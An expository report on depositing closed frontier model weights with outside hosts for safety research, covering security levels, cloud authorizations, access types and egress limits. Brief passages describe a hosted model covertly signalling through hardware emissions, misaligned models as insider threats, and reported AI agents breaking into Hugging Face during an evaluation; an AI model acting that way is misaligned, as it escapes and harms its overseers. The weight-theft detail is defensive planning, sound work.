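# Classified Government Clouds, National Laboratories and Universities as Hosts for Frontier Model Weights

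## Model weights, hosts and security ratings

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts its data well. The finished weights are stored as files, which for the largest models run to terabytes. A frontier model is one that matches or beats the most capable models of its day, and a closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private. Everyone else uses a closed model through an application programming interface (API), sending text to the developer's servers, which run the model and send text back.

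Outside safety researchers can learn a good deal that way, but they cannot examine a model's internals. One way to let them do so is a deposit, in which the developer places a copy of the weights with an outside organization under agreed conditions and researchers study it there. The main candidates to host a deposit in the United States are commercial clouds that the government has approved for its own data, national laboratories, and university computing centers.

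### What a copy gives its holder

RAND (2024), a US public policy research organization, explains in its report on securing weights that they are the part of a model most worth stealing because they contain the results of all the expensive work that went into it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND put the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

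Whoever holds a stolen copy of a model keeps control of it, because the developer can't suspend access or read logs as it can with an API account. The holder can also remove the safety training by training the model further, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of an industry task force on protecting AI data centers. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern models from Meta and Mistral.

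Size is the one property of model weights that helps a defender. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but not terabytes of weights. This is why there is interest in egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a protected system in a given time.

### The parties to a deposit, and what researchers gain

The depositor is the developer that owns the weights. The host is the organization responsible for keeping them and for admitting researchers. The operator runs the machines and may be a different organization from the host. For example, a federal agency could be the host while Amazon runs the data center. This arrangement fits RAND's category of on-premises deployment, in which a separate organization runs the model independently of its developer.

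Every deposit creates a second copy of the weights, which is its basic drawback. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes finding an additional, less secure copy, and RAND warns that such a copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive defense. A host with weaker security than the depositor therefore makes the model less secure, however well the depositor guards the original.

In exchange, researchers get white-box access, meaning access to a model's internals as well as its outputs. They can record activations, the intermediate values the network computes, and alter them to test whether a suspected internal cause produces a behavior. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples, to find out what it can still do despite its safety training.

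White-box access does not strictly require a deposit. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post about the gap in model access between developers' employees and outside researchers, distinguishes using AI to speed up one's own work from studying the AI itself. For study, the commenter wants developers to offer fine-tuning, access to internals, and the ability to write the start of the model's reply through their APIs. This would give researchers much of what a deposit gives them, without creating a second copy of the weights.

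Researchers who use an API depend on the developer, and the same discussion shows why that matters. Some commenters recalled that outsiders in the GPT-4 era could get keys to an unreleased base model more or less by asking in a chat message; others thought that access to unreleased models may now need the government's approval. One noted that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had received OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards for a test before release. Another said that Apollo Research, a safety evaluation group, had no version of Anthropic's Fable without the filters on AI research. These are remarks in a comment thread, and some participants said they could not discuss their access freely. Still, the terms plainly varied by developer and over time. A deposit would replace them with a written agreement and let a researcher rerun an experiment on the same weights a year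 later.

Closed models have already run on machines that their developers do not control. OpenAI put one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for the laboratory's scientists. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude ran on classified military networks as part of a toolkit from the contractor Palantir. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". All of these arrangements serve the government's own users. Independent researchers describe a different kind of access in *Model access for third-parties*, in which the weights stay with the developer. A deposit for independent safety research would have to put the weights on another organization's machines and let outsiders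 examine them there.

### The candidates

An accredited government cloud is a set of data centers that a commercial company runs for public-sector customers after officials have reviewed its security. Some hold only unclassified data. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, for example, records approval to hold sensitive but unclassified military information. Others are classified regions. Providers build these for classified data, keep them separate from the public internet and staff them with people who hold security clearances. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes its Secret Cloud as a region for intelligence agencies, the Defense Department, civilian agencies and defense contractors, and has opened a version of it to cleared companies.

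National laboratories are research institutions, most of them owned by the US Department of Energy. Universities, companies and nonprofit consortia run nearly all of them under contract. A few, including Los Alamos, design nuclear weapons and keep classified supercomputers for that work. Several also run open-science systems, which are research computers that many outside users can use for unclassified, publishable projects. A single laboratory may therefore offer two very different environments for storing model weights.

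A university computing center runs shared machines for the institution's faculty and students, and often for visiting grant-funded projects. Its staff help researchers install unusual software and publish their findings, which is roughly what a safety researcher would want from a host. However, the machines are meant to be open to many people. Some centers also keep a smaller protected enclave for medical records or export-controlled data.

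### RAND's five security levels

To compare such different places, a depositor needs some measure of how strong an attacker each could stop. The usual one is RAND's scale of security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND built it from interviews with about thirty experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. The team sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, then listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to armed break-in. Experts scored how likely a single operation by each category of attacker would be to succeed at each, from 1 to 5. A protective measure then went into the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly mount the attack it guards against. The definitions that came out, in brief:

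- SL1 can likely stop amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and mass attacks with no particular target.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attempts by professional hackers who spend moderate effort.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups, the sort that top states can run more than a hundred times a year.
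- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND uses "plausibly" rather than "likely" in its definition of SL5, the top level, and judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it. The difference between SL3 and SL4 matters a great deal for a host because RAND scored eight of the 38 attacks as infeasible for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. An organization with an excellent record against ordinary crime may never have had reason to defend against those eight.

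The scale is still in use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI data centers, uses RAND's term "SL5". In a 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few attempting parts of SL4. She said this was her own estimate, and it is now more than a year old.

### Controls, baselines and Impact Levels

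Government clouds have a different set of ratings, based on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security requirements called controls. A control might require a system to log every administrator's actions or govern how staff respond to a break-in. A baseline is a set of controls selected for systems of a given sensitivity.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) applies such baselines to commercial cloud services that federal agencies want to use. It long had three main ones, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach would do. Under new rules that began to take effect in July 2026, Low becomes Class B, Moderate becomes Class C and High becomes Class D, and a new Class A serves as an entry stage, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm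 Davis Wright Tremaine. Approvals under the older scheme stay active until at least the end of 2028.

The Defense Department adds its own scale of Impact Levels (ILs). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Levels 1 and 3 are missing because DISA merged them into levels 2 and 4 without renumbering the rest, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported. IL5 and IL6 both start from the FedRAMP High baseline and add controls for national security systems, the computers that support military and intelligence work.

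| Rating | Data allowed | Classified? | Typical users |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Low (Class B) | Federal data whose loss would do limited harm | No | Federal agencies |
| FedRAMP Moderate (Class C) | Federal data whose loss would do serious harm | No | Federal agencies |
| FedRAMP High (Class D) | Federal data whose loss would do severe harm | No | Federal agencies with the most sensitive unclassified work |
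| IL2 | Public data and low-sensitivity unclassified data | No | Anyone the provider chooses to serve, including the public |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect | No | Federal, state, local and tribal government, and supporting contractors |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified data of national security systems | No | Defense Department, federal agencies, and contractors running systems for them |
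| IL6 | Information up to Secret | Yes | Defense Department and other agencies on Secret networks, and their contractors |
| "IL7" | Above Secret, in press and official usage | Yes | Not set out in DISA's guide |

The War Department's May 2026 announcement covers "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7) network environments" but does not define IL7, the rating in the last row. Breaking Defense calls IL7 "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems". DISA's January 2025 guide only goes up to Secret. Above that level, it refers readers to other Defense Department policies and notes that the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds. A provider that advertises IL7 is therefore probably referring to Top Secret work, and a depositor should ask which rules the system met.

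None of these categories was designed for a private company's model. DISA's definition of controlled unclassified information excludes information that an organization outside the executive branch holds in its own systems and that did not come from a federal agency. Weights that a developer trained on its own machines fall outside that definition, and they are not classified unless the government has classified them. An agency that accepted weights for storage would have to decide for itself where they belong on the scale.

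### An authorization and a security level compared

NIST's *security authorization to operate* defines an authorization as a senior official's decision to let a system run and to explicitly accept the risk, based on an agreed set of controls. For commercial clouds used by the Defense Department, DISA first reviews a service and grants a provisional authorization, which its guide calls "an acknowledgement of risk". The customer's own official then decides whether to accept the risk for that customer's information. FedRAMP also leaves this decision to the customer. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people mistook its approval for a government-wide acceptance of risk, and gives this as one reason for replacing the word "authorization" with "certification".

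An authorization records that listed controls are in place and that someone with the authority to do so has accepted the remaining risk, whereas a security level is a claim about which attackers will fail. A cloud that satisfies every control in its baseline can still be breached by a foreign intelligence service that exploits an unknown software flaw, even though its authorization was accurate. In RAND's benchmarks, compliance with FedRAMP High is only one of about forty entries for SL4, alongside hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store and four independent layers of security. Protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most closely held Top Secret information is likewise only one entry on the longer SL5 list.

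One weakness of security levels is that no official body grants them. RAND says its benchmarks are not a compliance regime, and its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. An authorization at least involves an outside assessor, and DISA can revoke it. A host's statement that it has reached SL4 may be only its own opinion, so a depositor should ask who tested its security and against what.

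## Setting the requirement: the research to allow and the attackers to stop

A depositor can judge whether a host is secure enough only after deciding what researchers will do with the model and who might try to steal it. It is best to write both decisions down before approaching any host, because hosts describe themselves by the ratings they already hold, and a depositor without its own requirement can easily accept whatever those ratings cover. The two decisions also conflict, since most of the operations that make a deposit useful to researchers also help a thief.

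### The research to allow

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divided access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. They were writing about evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities, usually in the weeks before its release, but the same kinds of access matter for longer research on a deposited model.

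With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the outputs. The developer may give researchers much more than paying customers get, including a version without refusal training, versions saved partway through training, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), and a way to switch off the filters that screen prompts and replies. This access is enough to find many dangerous capabilities. It is a poor way to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, because a researcher can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

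Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. Researchers can see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each token, and use them to estimate, without sampling thousands of replies, how often it would give a dangerous answer. They can also fine-tune the model on their own data, which gives them a better estimate of the worst it could do.

White-box access gives researchers full access to a model's internals. Besides reading and changing activations, they can use gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would change the result. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to detect lying or deliberate underperformance on a test. They can also fine-tune with a custom loss function, choosing the formula that scores the model during training as well as the data. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January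 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence that it finds more problems therefore comes from open models, whose weights anyone can download. Closed models use much the same kind of network, so the findings probably carry over.

Charnock and colleagues then combined model access with information about the model and time to evaluate it, defining three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. AL3 includes white-box access, the developer's full internal test reports and more than 20 business days to work. Evaluators have had much less time than that. Outside groups got about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is too short to design a new kind of test or repeat one that failed. Depositing the weights with a host could give evaluators months to do this work.

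Labels such as "grey-box" are too vague to put in an agreement. Charnock and colleagues list viewing activations as a grey-box method, yet their Access Levels include activations only at AL3. A requirement should name each operation, such as reading activations, changing them, or fine-tuning a copy of the model.

The requirement should also state whether researchers can run their own code. The taxonomy has no entry for this, and the closest is fine-tuning with a custom loss function. If researchers choose from a fixed set of tools, the host's staff can check each tool once. But people who study model internals usually write their own programs, and every such program runs with access to the weights and could copy them, on purpose or through a bug.

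None of this requires giving researchers the weight files. A host could accept experiments and return results through an API, or have researchers work on site. Charnock and colleagues suggest both arrangements for developers.

### What each kind of access puts at risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to rate the risks. Their report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, draws on three online workshops in late 2025 and on input from 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluation groups and government. The resulting Access–Risk Matrix sets kinds of access against kinds of harm. A high rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. A medium rating means that the access helps but is not the main route, and a low one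 that it contributes little. These are the ratings most relevant to a deposit:

| Access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safety controls | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Not rated | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
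| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Machines that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to model internals, meaning the ability to change weights, activations or safety controls, carries the most risk overall. In addition to its high ratings in the table, it is rated high for weaponization, the use of a model to cause real harm. The ratings are expert opinion, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative and open to revision, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which supported the project, is also one of the developers that would grant this access. The conclusion is still plausible, because someone who can change a model can remove its safety training or plant a backdoor.

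A depositor should give the matrix's tampering ratings a little less weight than its theft ratings. Tampering is most serious when the altered model goes on to serve other people. A deposited copy has no customers, so if a researcher damages it, the host can delete it and load a clean one. Theft is permanent, and for theft, the matrix rates reading internals high and changing them only medium.

Reading a model's internals also rates high for accidental exposure. Hurel and colleagues give the example of LLaMA, which Meta distributed to approved researchers in February 2023 without restricting access to the files. The full weights then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is the closest precedent for a deposit going wrong, and it happened without a state attacker. Write access makes a theft worse, because the thief may get a version with its safety training already removed.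 Fine-tuned copies therefore need the same protection as the original, and the host should delete them when a project ends.

The last row of the table applies to the operator. Its administrators control the machines regardless of what the agreement allows researchers to do, and Hurel and colleagues describe this kind of access as the hardest to detect and revoke. They recommend controls such as credentials that expire automatically, logs of each session, and environments from which nobody can export data. They assign each control to the developer, or to the developer and evaluator jointly, because their framework has no separate host. A deposit agreement has to divide the same work among more parties.

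### What it takes to stop the strongest attackers

RAND's security levels describe attackers, but a depositor also needs to know what it takes to stop them. For SL5, the top level, Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, comes from a nonprofit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many others to later versions that will build on IL6. Few depositors will need the whole standard, but they can require parts of it.

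The outermost layer is an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside system. The network can link several buildings over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. An air gap alone is not enough. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among ways to attack AI systems.

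The weight enclaves are smaller isolated networks inside that network, and they hold the weights and the machines that need them. Training, fine-tuning, ordinary use of the model and research on its internals take place there. Each enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network cable may connect one enclave directly to another. If staff need to move more data out than the egress limit allows, they must carry it on encrypted physical media.

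Staff test and cryptographically sign each program before it can run in an enclave, and the AI chips run only programs with a valid signature. Thiergart and colleagues also prohibit interactive coding there, which would be a serious change for researchers. Someone studying a model's internals normally runs a few lines of code, looks at the result and tries something else. Under the draft, they would have to develop the program outside the enclave, perhaps on a less dangerous model, and then submit it for testing and signing. The checks also have to cover combinations of programs, since a series of individually harmless operations could together copy out the weights.

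The egress limit is the last barrier if the others fail. Under the draft, hardware enforces the limit, so it holds even against an undetected intruder. It works only if the model is much larger than the results that must cross the boundary. Otherwise, Thiergart and colleagues call for different controls.

Computers also leak information through the radio signals their circuits give off. The draft places the whole network in rooms that meet parts of the standard for facilities handling sensitive intelligence material, with radio shielding and no wireless devices. The racks in a weight enclave must also have their own shielding, which weakens signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. One reason the draft gives is that an advanced model could vary its hardware's emissions to communicate covertly.

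The remaining rules require two authorized staff to be in these rooms at all times and an escort for anyone without the highest of the draft's five private clearance levels. Two people must also approve sensitive operations on the weights, which limits the damage that one bribed or coerced employee can do.

Nobody can buy all of this today. The draft calls for AI chips that keep their memory closed to the computer they sit in, and Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the main processor for that protection. They also doubt that private background checks are good enough against such an attacker, and they leave open whether a company can credibly certify its own building. A government host has an advantage on both points because it can use official clearances and outside inspection.

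### Why the analysis has to run beside the weights

Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the egress limit. To show what a limit would do, the table compares a fast ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second with a limit of 100 kilobits per second. The example assumes a model with one trillion weights stored at 2 bytes each, or 2 terabytes (TB) in total. It also assumes that one of the model's layers produces 10,000 numbers per token, again at 2 bytes each, so that layer's activations for a million tokens come to 20 gigabytes (GB). The table also includes a million tokens of plain text, at about 4 bytes per token, and a probe with one number for each of the layer's 10,000 outputs.

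| What leaves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | About 5 years |
| One layer's activations, a million tokens | 20 GB | 2.7 minutes | About 18 days |
| A million tokens of text | 4 MB | Under a second | About 5 minutes |
| A probe for one layer | 20 KB | Under a second | 1.6 seconds |

At the lower rate, a thief would need about five years to send out the weights, but a researcher would wait 18 days for the raw data from a fairly small experiment. If the model had 100 layers, saving the activations from every layer for the same text would produce 2 TB, as much as the weights. A limit on volume therefore cannot block the weights while letting researchers export activations in bulk.

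The analysis therefore has to run beside the weights. A researcher's program would read the activations inside the enclave, reduce them to something small, such as a probe or a table of results, and send out only that. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that running a model requires full access to its weights. The enclave therefore needs computers in any case, and the activations are produced on them. Besides secure storage, a suitable host must have enough AI chips inside the enclave for the research, along with the researchers' software.

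A depositor can set the limit by dividing the size of the weights in bits by the time they must stay secret. For the 2 TB model and a period of two years, this gives about 250 kbit/s. That is too high, because a thief could compress the weights first. Rounding each one to 4 bits would cut the total to 0.5 TB, with some loss of quality, and the limit would have to fall to about 60 kbit/s. Smaller models also need lower limits, because there is less data to move. At 100 kbit/s, a thief could copy out a model with 100 billion weights at 2 bytes each in about six months.

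An egress limit does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, which is one reason for the two-person rules. It also does not prevent distillation, the training of a new model on another model's outputs. Even a limit of 100 kbit/s lets about a gigabyte of text, or some 270 million tokens, leave each day, so the host has to monitor the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume.

### How the model's age and danger change the requirement

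How strong an attacker the host must stop depends mainly on what a stolen copy would add to what the attacker can already get. If the model is several years old and freely downloadable models match it, a thief would gain little, and a state would have no reason to spend heavily on stealing it. A host at SL2 or SL3 would then probably be enough, and researchers could write and run code interactively without much harm.

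Age is only a rough guide to this. An old model with unusual knowledge of biological weapons could still be dangerous if nothing public matches it. Its architecture might also reveal methods that the developer still uses. Thiergart and colleagues would also protect research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model. The depositor should therefore compare the model with what is publicly available.

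If a model is ahead of anything public but behind the developer's best, a state-backed group might well try to steal its weights through an ordinary operation. SL4 is the natural target for such a model, with an egress limit and review of researchers' code. SL5 is appropriate for a current model that could automate much of AI research or give serious help with a weapon. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company approaching fully automated AI research. Since nobody is expected to be ready for SL5 before 2028, a developer with such a model can keep it on its own servers and offer outsiders deeper access there, or deposit an earlier model instead. Keeping the model makes sense only if the developer's own security is better than a host's.

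The models that most need white-box study are also the most dangerous to lose. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 after a significant jump in capability, and AL3 after a step change or when the decision to release depends on the results. A depositor can ease the conflict between research and security by allowing deep operations under tight conditions. For example, researchers could change any activation, but only through code that staff have reviewed.

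The hosted model may itself act against its host. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents undergoing a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat. They expect many defenses against states to help against misaligned models too, but their first draft has no measures specific to them.

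Suppose the trillion-weight model in the example is a year old and somewhat better than anything people can download. The depositor might require the following:

- Researchers may read and change activations, fine-tune copies, and run their own code after review.
- The original weights and every altered copy stay in one enclave, and outbound traffic stays below 60 kbit/s.
- The host can stop most standard operations by leading state-backed groups (SL4) for at least two years.
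- The depositor and host review these terms each year, and immediately if researchers find a dangerous capability that nobody knew about at the time of the deposit.

The immediate review matters because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that earlier tests missed, and a model that seemed safe enough for an SL4 host might need a more secure one. The host must therefore be able to suspend access and delete every copy at short notice.

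## What a government cloud authorization covers and leaves open

Officials have already reviewed the data centers of commercial clouds that hold government data, and several developers run closed models in them. These clouds therefore look like the easiest hosts for a deposit, but officials reviewed them as places for government data. A depositor still has to find out how well the provider separates the region from everything else, which tenants it may admit, and which ways of stealing weights the review never considered.

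### How the regions are built

FedRAMP High sets requirements for a cloud service and lets the provider decide how to meet them. AWS built a separate region, GovCloud, which opened in 2011. AWS keeps the region's infrastructure physically and logically isolated and states that US citizens on US soil operate it. Microsoft and Google have also obtained FedRAMP High authorization for services in their ordinary commercial data centers. A depositor who asks only for FedRAMP High may therefore get machines that share a building and a control system with thousands of other customers. IL5 is narrower because it limits who may share the infrastructure and who may administer it. Neither rating requires a region to be disconnected from the internet. Customers, or someone who has stolen their credentials, can sign in to GovCloud from an ordinary office.

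A Secret region has no connection to the internet, and customers reach it over private lines from their own secure facilities. AWS built its Secret Cloud to meet IL6 and Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503, under which intelligence agencies decide whether to accept a system's risk. The company opened its first Secret region in 2017 and a second in 2025, and also runs two Top Secret regions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). The Top Secret regions serve the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and their partners in civilian agencies, research centers and industry.

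Some Top Secret material must also be kept in a facility that meets ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' rules, which Thiergart and colleagues borrowed for their SL5 draft. By their summary, the walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and sensors must cover every entrance. Guards must answer an alarm within 5 minutes if staff leave material out, or within 15 minutes if they lock it in approved containers. Ordinary Secret data does not need such a facility, so a Top Secret region probably protects weights better physically than a Secret one, though providers publish too little about either to be sure.

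A classified region is still much larger than a weight enclave. Many agencies and contractors connect to it from their own networks and run their own software there. Disconnecting from the public internet removes the most common route for a remote attacker, but weights deposited in a Secret region would still need their own boundary inside it.

### Which providers and models are there now

GovCloud has the widest choice of models. AWS lists Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series, xAI's Grok, Amazon's own Nova and open models such as Meta's Llama as available through its Bedrock service. AWS says Bedrock meets FedRAMP Class D (the new name for High), IL4 and IL5. Individual models may be cleared later than the region itself, and AWS directs customers to a separate list of which models it has cleared for which level.

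OpenAI also sells to agencies directly. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the company offered its GPT-5.6 models for government work through a FedRAMP-authorized version of ChatGPT Enterprise. The military's main unclassified platform is GenAI.mil. Its ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government hold IL5 accreditation, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*.

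The models on classified networks changed during 2026. In May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* committed eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle) to provide resources for deployment at both IL6 and IL7. The department gave no dates or prices, and a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. An agreement to deploy software on the department's networks is not an authorization to run a cloud region. Reflection, for example, is a startup that develops models. Microsoft, Google and Oracle sell classified cloud services, and a depositor considering any of those three should ask for the current authorization letter and the list of services it covers.

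Anthropic is missing from the list because of a contract dispute with the department. In September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that users of Maven, Palantir's military software, now had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

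| Environment | Rating | Closed frontier models reported there |
|---|---|---|
| AWS GovCloud | FedRAMP High (Class D), IL4, IL5 | Claude, GPT, Grok, Nova |
| GenAI.mil | IL5 for the two tools named | ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government |
| Military classified networks | IL6 and "IL7" | ChatGPT and Grok, with Claude on its way out |

These deployments matter to a depositor because running a model requires its weights. If a developer sells a model through GovCloud, a copy is already on Amazon's machines in the region. Depositing the same model there would add an organization and a group of researchers as risks, but not a new cloud company.

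Customers in these deployments get much less access than a deposit is meant to provide. Bedrock gives them an API, but one official told Vincent that GenAI.mil users have no API access and cannot build agents. AWS says that no operator, including its own staff and the model's developer, can reach the weights "during inference", meaning while the model is answering prompts. This claim does not cover storage, fine-tuning or a researcher's program that reads activations. A deposit would need all three, probably on rented machines outside Bedrock, and the host would have to build the protections around them.

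### Whether a nonprofit or university can rent a Secret region

An independent nonprofit or an ordinary university department with no government customer cannot rent a Secret region, even if the provider is willing to sell, because tenants need a facility clearance. This clearance is the government's decision that an organization may have access to classified information, and the rules tie it to government work.

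Until AWS opened its Secret Cloud for Industry in mid-2026, even cleared contractors mostly had to build their own classified computing rooms. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* (2026) describes it as the first service of its kind for defense contractors and some research institutions. The service holds a provisional authorization at IL6. Amazon lists the eligible tenants as defense contractors, federally funded research and development centers, and university-affiliated research centers, all overseen by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). Both kinds of research center do long-term work for a government sponsor. RAND runs several federally funded centers, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins is university-affiliated.

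For everyone else, the route to a tenancy has several steps:

1. A sponsor asks for the clearance. Under the federal rule, set out in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, an organization cannot apply for itself. The sponsor must be a government contracting office or a contractor that already has a clearance.
2. DCSA checks the reason. According to DCSA's *Submitting a Sponsorship Request External*, the agency confirms that the organization needs classified information to perform work on a classified contract.
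3. DCSA examines the organization. It must be organized and located in the United States, have a record of lawful dealing, and be free of foreign ownership or influence that the agency considers incompatible with the national interest. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must all have clearances.
4. DCSA separately approves the organization's ability to store classified material, if it will hold any.
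5. AWS connects the tenant by a private line from a secure facility that the tenant already has.

Individual researchers then need their own clearances. Safety groups with overseas donors or foreign directors should expect questions at the third step.

Most safety research would fail at the second step. Closed weights are not classified, so a foundation's grant to study them creates no need for classified information, however sensitive the model. Under the rules in eCFR, DCSA can also end a clearance once the need has gone, and the organization must then return or dispose of its classified material. A lab that lost its contract halfway through a three-year deposit could also lose its place in the region.

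Three arrangements could get around this, each involving a government customer. An agency could rent the region and act as host. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, would be a natural candidate. An agency could also request a limited clearance for one narrow contract, but it must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk. Or a developer that already has a classified contract could sponsor a safety group as its subcontractor, though the group would then be working for the company whose model it studies.

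A FedRAMP High region is much easier to enter. FedRAMP reviews the provider's service for federal agencies and does not require the provider's other customers to hold clearances. The provider decides whom to admit. AWS, for instance, opens GovCloud to companies and organizations in the United States as well as to agencies, after verifying their identity. A safety nonprofit could plausibly have an account within weeks.

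But such a tenant would have only part of an authorization, because a nonprofit has no official of its own to accept the remaining risk. Its system would run on hardware that meets IL5, but nobody would have examined the system itself unless the depositor required it. The deposit agreement should name someone to review the system and accept or refuse the remaining risk.

### What the assessors look at

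A FedRAMP review has three main parts. The provider first implements the High baseline, roughly 400 controls from NIST's catalog, including encryption, background checks, logging, backups and the handling of break-ins. An accredited assessor, whom the provider hires, then examines documents, interviews staff, tests the controls and tries to break in. Finally, the provider must keep showing that the controls work by scanning its systems for known flaws, reporting the results and having an assessor return each year.

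This is valuable to a depositor. Few universities could implement as many controls, let alone pay someone to test them every year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from a Washington think tank, concludes that the established standards work well in the environments they were written for, and recommends the same NIST high-impact controls as a starting point for AI data centers.

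The authorization review covers only the provider's service. AWS advertises that customers "inherit" its compliance, but this applies only to the buildings, machines and software that AWS runs. The assessors who approved GovCloud did not review what the host builds on top. In a deposit, that includes the enclave, the system for reviewing researchers' code, the store of fine-tuned copies and the check on outgoing results, which together determine whether a dishonest researcher can steal the model.

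### Where weights fall outside the controls

The Foundation for American Innovation compared the common standards, including NIST's catalog, with the needs of a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. A deposit is smaller and does no large-scale training, so some of the problems are less serious, but others remain and one or two get worse.

**Accelerator memory and the links between chips.** Weights can stay encrypted on disk, but an AI chip, or accelerator, has to decrypt them to use them. The 2 TB, trillion-weight model in the earlier example would need at least eleven chips with 192 GB of memory each. These chips constantly exchange data over a fast internal network. Ordinary security standards assume that defenders can put a firewall or an inspection device between parts of a network, but the Foundation for American Innovation found that no such inspection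 points exist inside these networks.

Thiergart and colleagues want each chip to prove its identity to the others before exchanging data, encrypt the links between them, and resist physical tampering. Each chip would also support attestation, a signed record of the software it started with, so that a depositor could check a machine remotely before sending the weights to it. Current chips do only part of this, and their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks, so an authorization cannot assure depositors of all these protections.

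The draft suggests that, until better chips arrive, current ones run only a small set of fixed programs verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. This is practical for a company answering prompts, but it would rule out much of the work of researchers who want to write new programs daily.

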